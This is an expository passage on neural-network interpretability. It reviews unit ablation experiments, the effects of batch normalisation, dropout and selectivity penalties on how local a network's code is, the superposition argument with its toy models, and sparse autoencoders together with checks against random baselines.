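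Removing other units had similar effects. Without a unit that responds to waterfalls, the network's accuracy on "waterfall" fell by 50 points, and its accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. In the ImageNet network, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". For more than half of the units in conv5 of the Places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Each removal also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, which had no evident connection with what the unit detects.

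Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a highly class-selective unit did less damage to their network's overall accuracy than removing a less selective one, but they found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. A unit's match with a visual concept also predicted the damage to its worst-hit class, though less strongly, which makes sense if a bed detector helps with several kinds of room. Only the total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

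They also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and applied it to the units of two others. The classifier used only a unit's scores on Network Dissection's concepts and named the right class 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. A label such as "bed" is therefore informative about what the network uses the unit for, though the prediction is usually wrong.

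### Why random directions are the necessary control

The worst-hit class's drop in accuracy is the largest of 365 noisy measurements, so it tends to be large even when the removal affects all classes equally. Suppose removing a unit switches 5% of the answers in every class between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. With 200 test images per class, as in Zhou and colleagues' Places experiments, chance would move the accuracy of a typical class by about 1.6 points up or down, and the largest of the 365 drops would be about 5 points. With 50 test images for each of 1,000 classes, as in their ImageNet experiments, the largest drop would be about 10 points.

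The drops for beds and waterfalls are far too large for this explanation, and the damaged classes match what the units respond to. The claim about more than half of the units, though, needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues made one by randomly rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotating back. This removes a random direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it intact. They also computed the worst-hit class for each of these directions, so the bias from picking the largest drop affects both the units and the baseline.

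Removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last group of convolutional layers in ResNet18. Removing a unit also had a larger effect on overall accuracy, but the difference was tiny.

The lamp unit from the discussion of the rotation test, which had a value of 40 on a lamp, shows how this can happen. Removing it changes the activation vector by 40, while removing a random direction changes the vector by only about 5.6 (1/16 of its length of 89). A rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so removing a unit takes away as much squared activation as removing a random direction, averaged over all axes and images. But a selective unit's share is concentrated in a few images, where removing it can change the network's answer. Removing a random direction takes a little from almost every image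 and seldom changes the answer.

The 2017 rotation test showed that units match human labels better than random directions do. Zhou and colleagues' measure also favours single units, and it uses no concept labels, only the network's accuracy on its classes. Like the earlier test, however, it compares units with typical mixtures of units rather than with the best one. Removing the best mixture might damage a class more than removing any single unit would.

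### Removing groups of units

Classes depend on several units. Zhou and colleagues searched for these units greedily, at each step removing the remaining conv5 unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a chosen class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units changed almost nothing. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the chosen units, because the researchers seem to have selected them on the same validation images they used to measure the drop in accuracy.

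Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by ranking the units on training images and measuring the drop in accuracy on held-out images. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes and removed units from its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could tell it from all the others, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows their results for "ski resort".

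| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for the class "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The class is typical of the 365 in depending on a small group of units. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

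A class therefore depends on about 4% of the layer, which is many more units than one but far fewer than all of them. With 20 units for each of 365 classes, the groups have to overlap, and the average unit belongs to about 14 of them. This code is distributed for scenes but can still be local for snow and mountains. As with the label "wheel", whether the code is local or distributed depends on the concept.

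Bau and colleagues also found that the units that mattered to the most classes matched visual concepts most closely. Units that were important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This is some evidence against the view that interpretable units are a distraction, but it is consistent with the conclusion of Morcos and colleagues that a preference for a single class is a poor guide to importance. Comparing these results with the effect of removing the 20 most damaging of 512 rotated directions would show how much the results depend on the unit axes.

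In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by what they appear to represent, rather than by the damage done by removing them, as in all the experiments above. They used a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, in this case of a church. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how well each unit's activation map matched the trees in the finished pictures, and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them.

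Forcing 20 "door" units to a high value added doors readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but hardly ever in the sky or on a tree. The units therefore influence what the network draws, but other parts of the network also affect it. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees left nearly half of the tree area, so other units must also contribute to trees.

### What a small loss can mean

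How much a single unit matters depends heavily on how many others there are. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on MNIST with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6% of test digits correctly. Removing unit 12 of the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network lost most of its ability to recognise 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points and affected mainly the 1s. Removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4 points, and removing any one of three other units had a similarly small effect. The incoming weights of these four units had barely changed from their random starting values, so the network seems never to have learned to use them.

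Unit 19 is much easier to interpret than unit 12 but matters much less to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues would expect. But in a layer of 20 units, both kinds are necessary.

In wide layers, where most single removals do little damage, a small loss is ambiguous. Suppose a network labels an image "bedroom" whenever the bedroom score is above 4, and a certain image scores 10. The layer could produce that score in several ways:

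| How the layer produces the score | Score after removing one unit | Score after removing two |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units add 0.25 each | 9.75 | 9.5 |
| Two identical bed detectors add 5 each | 5 | 0 |
| The removed units add nothing; others supply the 10 | 10 | 10 |

After a single removal, the answer is still "bedroom" in every row. Ablating units one by one therefore cannot distinguish a distributed code from redundant copies or from a unit that the network does not use. The redundant copies in the second row are a local code, because each unit is a good bed detector. Removing units in pairs would reveal two copies but not three, and a layer of 256 units already has 32,640 pairs.

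Some units do have copies, or at least partial ones. When Meyes and colleagues removed units in pairs, the loss in accuracy sometimes exceeded the sum of the losses from removing each unit alone. After they removed both unit 12 and unit 19, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognised after losing either one. Amjad and colleagues found an even clearer case in a layer of 500 units. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to stop the network from classifying at all, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

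Retraining can also restore most of the accuracy that a network loses when units are removed. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and then retrained only the layers after the damaged one. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct class is among the network's top five answers, was within 1 percentage point of its original level. Even with about 80% of a layer's filters gone, further retraining brought it to within 4 points. The remaining filters evidently carried most of the necessary information, but the later layers had to be retrained to use it.

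Removing a unit can also cause a large loss of accuracy when another unit carries the same information. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish prunable units, whose removal changes the output little, from redundant units, whose values are a weighted sum of other units' values. They prove that a layer can have either kind without the other. Suppose two units always have the same value u, and the next layer gives them weights of 5 and −4. Together they contribute 5u − 4u = u. Removing the second unit leaves 5u, and removing the first leaves −4u. Either removal may badly damage the output because the two weights no longer offset each other, even though the units carry exactly the same information.

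The damage also depends on the constant to which a unit is clamped. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping to the mean did more damage than clamping to zero, but Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which it did slightly less. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out a more basic limit: ablation cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place, because it removes them only after the network has learned its weights with them present. Answering that question requires changing the training. They also describe an ablation experiment that would address the dispute over units and directions more directly than a comparison with random directions does.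 The experiment would remove the units selective for a feature such as curves and, separately, a direction that detects curves by combining several units. If removing the combined direction lowers accuracy on round objects more than removing the single units does, the network relies more on the distributed representation.

Redundant copies would complicate even this test. If two identical units both detect curves, the combined direction has equal weights of 0.71 on each, and setting the score along it to zero sets both units to zero. That would do more damage than removing either unit alone, so the result would look like evidence of a distributed code even though each unit detects curves by itself.

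## How training changes the share carried by single units

To find out whether a network needs selective units, researchers have to change its training and compare the resulting units. Two such changes, batch normalisation and dropout, are standard techniques that engineers use for reasons unrelated to interpretability. A more direct experiment adds a penalty on class selectivity to the loss.

### Batch normalisation

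Batch normalisation standardises each unit separately during training by subtracting the unit's mean over the current batch of images and dividing by the standard deviation. It then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and four without it. Many units in the networks without it were highly selective for one class. Class selectivity was substantially lower in the networks with batch normalisation, but the mutual information between units and classes was higher.

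Selectivity can fall while mutual information rises. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires for only one of them has a selectivity of 1 but gives just 0.47 bits of information about the class, because it does not fire on nine images out of ten. The unit described earlier that fires equally for five of the ten has a selectivity of only 0.38 but gives 1 bit. Identifying the class takes 3.3 bits and so requires several units of this kind, which means the shift is towards a distributed code. However, the networks without batch normalisation also contained dead units, which never activate and so carry no information, and this may explain part of the rise in mutual information.

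Two other measures are consistent with the fall in selectivity. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of their scene-trained AlexNet. Overall accuracy was about the same, but removing a unit did less damage to the class it affected most. Bau and colleagues made the same change to the AlexNet they had used for Network Dissection and found significantly fewer concept detectors in conv5. The number of detectors hardly varied when they trained the original version three more times from different starting weights, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

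Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation evens out the scales of the units, making it easier for the axes to rotate during training. They present this as an intuition and did not test it. The axes cannot have become fully arbitrary, because batch normalisation and the ReLU both treat each unit separately. In Zhou and colleagues' ResNet18, which includes batch normalisation, removing single units still hurt performance on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did.

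This difference in training may also partly explain the dispute over ablation, because Morcos and colleagues' main convolutional networks used batch normalisation and the AlexNet with the bed and waterfall units did not.

### Two opposite findings on dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's units to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Its effect on conv5 depends on where it is applied. The original AlexNet uses dropout only in its fully connected layers. When Bau and colleagues removed it, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Zhou and colleagues instead added dropout to conv5, switching off half of its activation maps at each step. The trained network's accuracy was 2% lower, but removing a single unit did much less damage to the most affected class, and far fewer units matched a concept. Zhou and colleagues concluded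 that dropout had spread class information across the layer.

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, reported the opposite, that more dropout produced more local codes. They used generated data instead of photographs. Each input was a list of 500 zeros and ones and belonged to one of ten classes. All members of a class had ones in the same block of 50 places, and a random third of their other entries were also ones. The network had a single hidden layer and learned to classify every input correctly.

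Gale and colleagues counted a hidden unit as a local code only if its values for one class did not overlap with its values for any other input. This criterion is much stricter than high class selectivity, which compares only averages. They trained between 220 and 310 networks at each dropout rate.

| Dropout rate | Mean number of local codes | Largest number in one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 34 |
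| 20% | 16.1 | 29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 125 |

The two conclusions disagree less than they seem to. At a dropout rate of 50%, which Zhou and colleagues used, the count was only 12% higher than without dropout, and at 20% it was slightly lower. The large increases came at rates that engineers seldom use because such rates slow training.

The two groups also measured different things, and redundant copies would affect their measures in opposite ways. If a network has three identical bed detectors instead of one, it has three times as many local codes, but removing any one of them does almost no damage. Gale and colleagues suspect that their networks contained such copies, since 74 local codes for ten classes is about seven per class. Morcos and colleagues had already proposed that a network could become robust to dropout by copying information, but with only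 as many copies as the dropout rate required. In their tests on MNIST, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels quickly lost accuracy.

Copying cannot fully explain the results of either study. At a dropout rate of 90%, seven copies of a detector would all be dropped in almost half of the training steps, so other units must have contributed too. Copying also would not explain why fewer of Zhou and colleagues' units matched a concept, because each copy of a bed detector still matches beds.

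The remaining differences between the designs may account for this:

- AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units for 365 scene classes, which leaves little room for copies. A hidden layer of 500 units, one of the sizes Gale and colleagues used, has 50 for each of their ten classes.
- AlexNet can move information to another layer. With dropout on conv5, removing a single unit from conv4 did more damage than before, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as compensation. A network with one hidden layer does not have this option.
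- The generated classes have a block of ones that every member shares. When Gale and colleagues switched about 40% of that block to zeros at random, the local codes disappeared. Photographs of bedrooms have no feature that is as reliable.

Bau and colleagues found some evidence that the number of units in a layer matters. When they tripled conv5 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with an average of each activation map, the network had many more concept detectors and about the same accuracy. But widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Adding dropout to a wide conv5 would test whether a network with enough units copies information instead of scattering it.

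Gale and colleagues also varied the format of the output. In the networks above, each class had its own pattern over 50 output units. When they instead used one output unit per class, as image classifiers do, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer. They infer that local codes are unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep network. That inference fits poorly with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on 20 classes concentrated most of those classes in fewer fc7 units.

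### Penalising selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity directly. They trained networks to minimise

loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity,

where the mean is taken over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and a larger value in either direction has a stronger effect. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective.

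A network trained with the penalty can learn another way to classify, which a finished network cannot do when its units are ablated. Redundant copies of a unit are also less of a problem because the penalty applies to all of them.

The table shows the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting.

| α | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
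|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| +5 | not given | about 25% |

A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others. At 0.12, it responds only about 1.3 times as strongly. The network could therefore lose most of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and a moderate reduction improved accuracy. As selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped by increasing amounts.

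On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little harm. ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and around 2% when it fell by a factor of about 20. VGG16 lost 0.5% when its selectivity fell to a fifth. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, and in ResNet18 even the smallest reward tested did so. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the possibility that the units had become selective merely by being inactive on most images. At a reward strength that already reduced accuracy, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs.

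A network might avoid the penalty by rotating its class information off the unit axes. Single units would then look unselective, while weighted sums of them stayed as selective as before. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos first compared penalised and ordinary networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so rotation cannot account for the whole change. Leavitt and Morcos then searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, although it always stayed above the selectivity of the units.

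In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output protects these layers. If the units in these layers became less selective, as units did on average, then class information there did move from single units into mixtures.

The experiment shows that a network can classify well when its units have little preference for any class, but not that ordinary networks work this way. The gain on Tiny ImageNet also does not prove that selectivity itself is harmful, since an added penalty can improve accuracy on new images simply by making the training set harder to memorise. The index also averages over positions and images, so a unit can score close to zero and still respond to different classes in different parts of the image.

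Whether selectivity helps also depends on the test. In a later study, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural image corruptions, while increasing it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

It is unclear why networks develop selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* by measuring selectivity throughout the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly and settled at a lower level in the first three of the network's four modules, but stayed high in the last.

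Removing the most selective units from the first three modules did more damage early in training than later, though the pattern was weak in the second module. Even early in training, removing units from these modules in random order did more damage than removing the most selective ones. In the last module, removing the most selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

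Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity penalty to the first three modules. With a very strong penalty (α = −20) from the start, accuracy was significantly lower throughout training. When they introduced the same penalty after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as an unpenalised one. A mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference even from the start, which agrees with the 2020 results. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

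They speculate that early selectivity is a shortcut. At the start of training, the network behaves almost like a linear one, and early and late layers have similar activations. The late layers may therefore use crude class detectors in the early layers before better features develop. On this account, the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are largely left over from that phase.

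The penalty experiment is stronger evidence for the importance of the first epoch than for the shortcut explanation. When mean selectivity is 0.3, a penalty of α = −20 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 from guessing among 1,000 classes. Any competing goal of that size might harm an untrained network. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the units would show whether selectivity is what matters.

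Concept detectors seem to last longer than early class selectivity. In Bau and colleagues' AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or just over one epoch, and the trained network still had many. Some units changed what they detected during training. Zhou and colleagues followed one that detected roads before it detected cars.

### What this means for comparing networks

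Accuracy is a poor guide to how local a network's code is. Bau and colleagues' AlexNet reached 50.0% without batch normalisation and 50.5% with it, despite the large difference in concept detectors. The 80% fall in the rotation test applies to the AlexNet they rotated, and it could be quite different for a network with batch normalisation, dropout in its convolutional layers or wider layers. Researchers have to test each kind of network, and often each layer, to find out whether single units are a good place to look for concepts.

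## The superposition argument and the case for sparse dictionaries

Some layers have many units that match a concept and others have few, and a single layer can contain both clean detectors and polysemantic units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation: when there are more useful concepts than a layer has dimensions, training can pack the extra ones along overlapping directions. If this is true (claim 3), researchers need a list with more directions than the layer has units. That reasoning became the main justification for sparse dictionary learning in language models.

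### The premises

Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for whatever a network represents. They don't settle on a definition, but their working one is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit to. Their argument has five premises.

The first premise of the superposition argument is that a layer represents each feature as a direction, and that its activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

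Premise 2: More features are useful to the network than the layer has dimensions.

Premise 3: Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs.

Premise 4: A high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost perpendicular.

Premise 5: A nonlinearity such as the ReLU can filter out the small errors that overlapping directions cause.

Premise 1 is stronger than claim 1 because it requires features to account for the whole activation vector, whereas a read-out for "dog" can succeed whatever else the vector contains. Elhage and colleagues cite word-vector arithmetic and the interpretable units in vision networks as support. They also argue that networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so the next layer can read a feature in one step if the feature is a direction.

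To support premise 2, they point out that a vision network might benefit from representing every species of plant and animal and every manufactured object, and a language model from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. These examples show that many features would be useful, but not that any network has learned them. The examples also support premise 3, since most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head and most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

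Premise 4 is a mathematical fact. The number of directions that can keep all their overlaps below a fixed small limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the overlaps cannot all be zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, cite the classical bound, under which the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least

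√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For 2,560 directions in a layer of 256 units, this is about 0.06. A single active feature then adds little to the score of any other, but these contributions accumulate. If every overlap is 0.06 in size with a random sign, 16 active features of strength 1 typically add about 0.24 to the score of an inactive one, and 256 add almost 1, nearly as much as if the inactive feature were present. Packing in extra features therefore works only if few are active at once.

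### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training actually produces superposition when features are numerous and rare. In their toy model, the input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix rebuilds it with the help of a bias b and a ReLU:

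h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The entries of WᵀW off the diagonal are the overlaps between directions, so they show how much each feature interferes with each of the others. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best solution gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on how often the features are zero. When Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of varying importance with m = 2, it represented only the two most important ones if the features were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented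 all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The simplest case of superposition is an opposite pair, in which two features share one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact when only one feature is active, but when both are active, the network can recover only their difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that as the features become rarer, the ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, while the best linear read-out never recovers more than half.

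### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows how the filtering works and how it fails. It has five directions of length 1, numbered in order around a circle and spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and directions that are not neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the result for a bias of −0.31 when the active features have strength 1.

| Active features | Scores of features 1 to 5 before the bias | Output after bias and ReLU |
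|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the bias cancels the interference with its two neighbours and the ReLU removes the negative scores, so only feature 1 remains, at reduced strength. Two neighbouring features active together are also recovered correctly. But when features 1 and 3, 144 degrees apart, are active together, both disappear and feature 2, which lies between them, falsely appears. A better read-out could not avoid this error, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2, which is the same activation vector that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62.

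Whether such errors matter depends on how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time. If the features are independent, 77% of inputs have no active features, 20% have exactly one and 2% have more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more active features.

The ReLU makes the pentagon worthwhile. We can compare losses on the five inputs in which a single feature has strength 1, weighting all features equally. A network that gives two features perpendicular directions and ignores the other three has a total squared error of 3. The pentagon without a ReLU or bias has an error of 7.5, all from interference, so a linear network does better by ignoring three features. Adding the ReLU and bias removes the interference and leaves only the shortfall from 1 to 0.69, which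 reduces the error to about 0.5.

Larger models can have more features active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the same formula for features that are either on or off, and work out when its output identifies exactly the active ones. If the layer must handle every possible combination, their guarantees for well-spread directions allow on the order of √d active features. If the active features are random and a small chance of error is acceptable, the limit is on the order of d/log n. For a million features (n) in 10,000 dimensions (d), these limits are roughly 100 and 700, ignoring constant factors.

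Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic toy-model results, which show that ordinary training can produce superposition when premises 2 and 3 hold by design. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, where nobody knows the true features.

### Why features sometimes align with units

The toy model's hidden layer h has no privileged basis. Rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the network behaves identically and its hidden units are as arbitrary as the coordinates of a word vector. Most of the vision layers in the dispute apply a ReLU to each unit, which encourages features to align with units. A feature with its own unit passes through the ReLU without interference from other features, while features that share a unit can push each other above or below zero. Superposition works against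 this alignment because there are more features than units.

Elhage and colleagues studied when units serve one feature and when they serve several, using a network that had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features in a hidden layer of 40 ReLU units. The obvious solution, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two units per feature, so without sharing units the layer can compute only 20 features. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every unit served a single feature. At 10%, a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

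In between, a single layer contained both kinds of unit. The most important features mostly had their own units, and less important ones shared. Many units had a large weight on one feature and small weights on others, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature. Someone who looked only at such a unit's top examples would think it responded only to that feature.

Researchers had seen a similar pattern in vision networks, and Elhage and colleagues regard the similarity as support for their account. They also report that the share of polysemantic units in GoogLeNet increases with depth, and suggest that this is because features in later layers are rarer. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and polysemantic units can have other causes.

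### A distributed code without superposition

A rotation can make every unit polysemantic without adding any features. Suppose a layer with two units and no ReLU has a local code, with "dog" on unit 1 and "striped" on unit 2. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the direction for "dog" to (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for "striped" to (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now help represent both concepts, so the code is fully distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense.

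Yet the concepts do not interfere. A dog at strength 4 with stripes at strength 3 produces the activation vector (0.71, 4.95). Its score along the "dog" direction is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 4.95 = 4, and its score along the "striped" direction is −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 4.95 = 3. Both scores match the original strengths exactly. Rotating the axes back by 45 degrees restores the local code. Two directions describe the layer completely, so a larger dictionary would add nothing.

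Elhage and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than units. A layer has superposition if its features outnumber its dimensions, as in the pentagon. They also note that "distributed" has two meanings in the literature. Suppose a network has to represent 16 items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. It could use four units for the shapes and four for the colours, or give each item its own on-off pattern over four units. People call both codes distributed, but Elhage and colleagues count only the four-unit code as superposition, because it has a separate feature for each of the 16 items. The eight-unit code has eight features, one per unit, and represents each item as a combination of a shape and a colour.

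Needing 8 or 40 units to read a concept is consistent with both a rotated code and superposition. Finding better axes is enough for a rotated code, but a layer with superposition needs more directions than it has dimensions.

### From superposition to a dictionary

If the premises hold, each activation vector a in a layer has the form

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n,

where n is larger than the number of dimensions and most of the strengths z are zero. Interpreting the layer then means finding the directions d₁ to d_n and the few that are active on each input. A rotation or a principal component analysis cannot do this, because it returns at most one direction per dimension. Assigning each activation vector to a single cluster cannot do it either, because several features may be active together.

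Sparsity makes the problem solvable. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a weighted sum of those directions. In the pentagon, 0.62d₂ also equals d₁ + d₃, and only a preference for fewer active features selects the description that uses d₂ alone. If features are rare, that description is usually the right one.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition under which a vector has only one sparse description. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, a vector made from at most m directions cannot be made from any other set of m or fewer. In the pentagon, any three directions are dependent but no two are, so the spark is 3 and uniqueness is guaranteed only when a single feature is active.

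That condition assumes a known dictionary. When researchers also have to learn the directions, many different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations. The difficulties Elhage and colleagues list include the unknown number of features and the size of the computation for a large language model. They considered training networks without superposition instead. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations eliminated superposition but increased the error. Learning a dictionary after training does not change the network.

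### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer list z of non-negative values, called latents. Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

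where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, with λ setting the balance between them. In the pentagon, describing 0.62d₂ by feature 2 alone incurs a penalty of 0.62λ, while describing it by features 1 and 3 incurs 2λ. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. Some later versions, called TopK autoencoders, instead keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero.

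Like the output step of the toy model, the encoder computes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. This makes it fast but limited. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a linear read-out that must handle every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as the square of their number. A search for the sparsest description can succeed with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder is too simple to learn the solutions such a search would find, which are the ones existing guarantees cover.

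The first well-known results for language models came in 2023. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They found interpretable features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Later work scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. According to Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries usually have 16 to 64 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

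### How much of the result comes from training?

Interpretable features are weak evidence of learned structure if an untrained network yields them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored a latent by having a language model describe what activated it, then having a language model use that description to judge whether markings in new text correctly showed where the latent was active.

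Trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, especially for the larger models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two for a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. Heap and colleagues then tested a control in which a word received a new random vector each time it appeared. The control scored close to chance, so the high scores for random networks seem to depend on the same word always producing the same input. Text already has a sparse structure, and a random network may just preserve it.

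In random networks, latents in every layer tended to respond to one or a few specific words. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The autoencoders therefore detected an effect of training, but the usual interpretability score did not measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder's training instead. In one baseline, the dictionary directions kept their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder stayed fixed at random values. The table compares the scores they report for these baselines with those of fully trained autoencoders.

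| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

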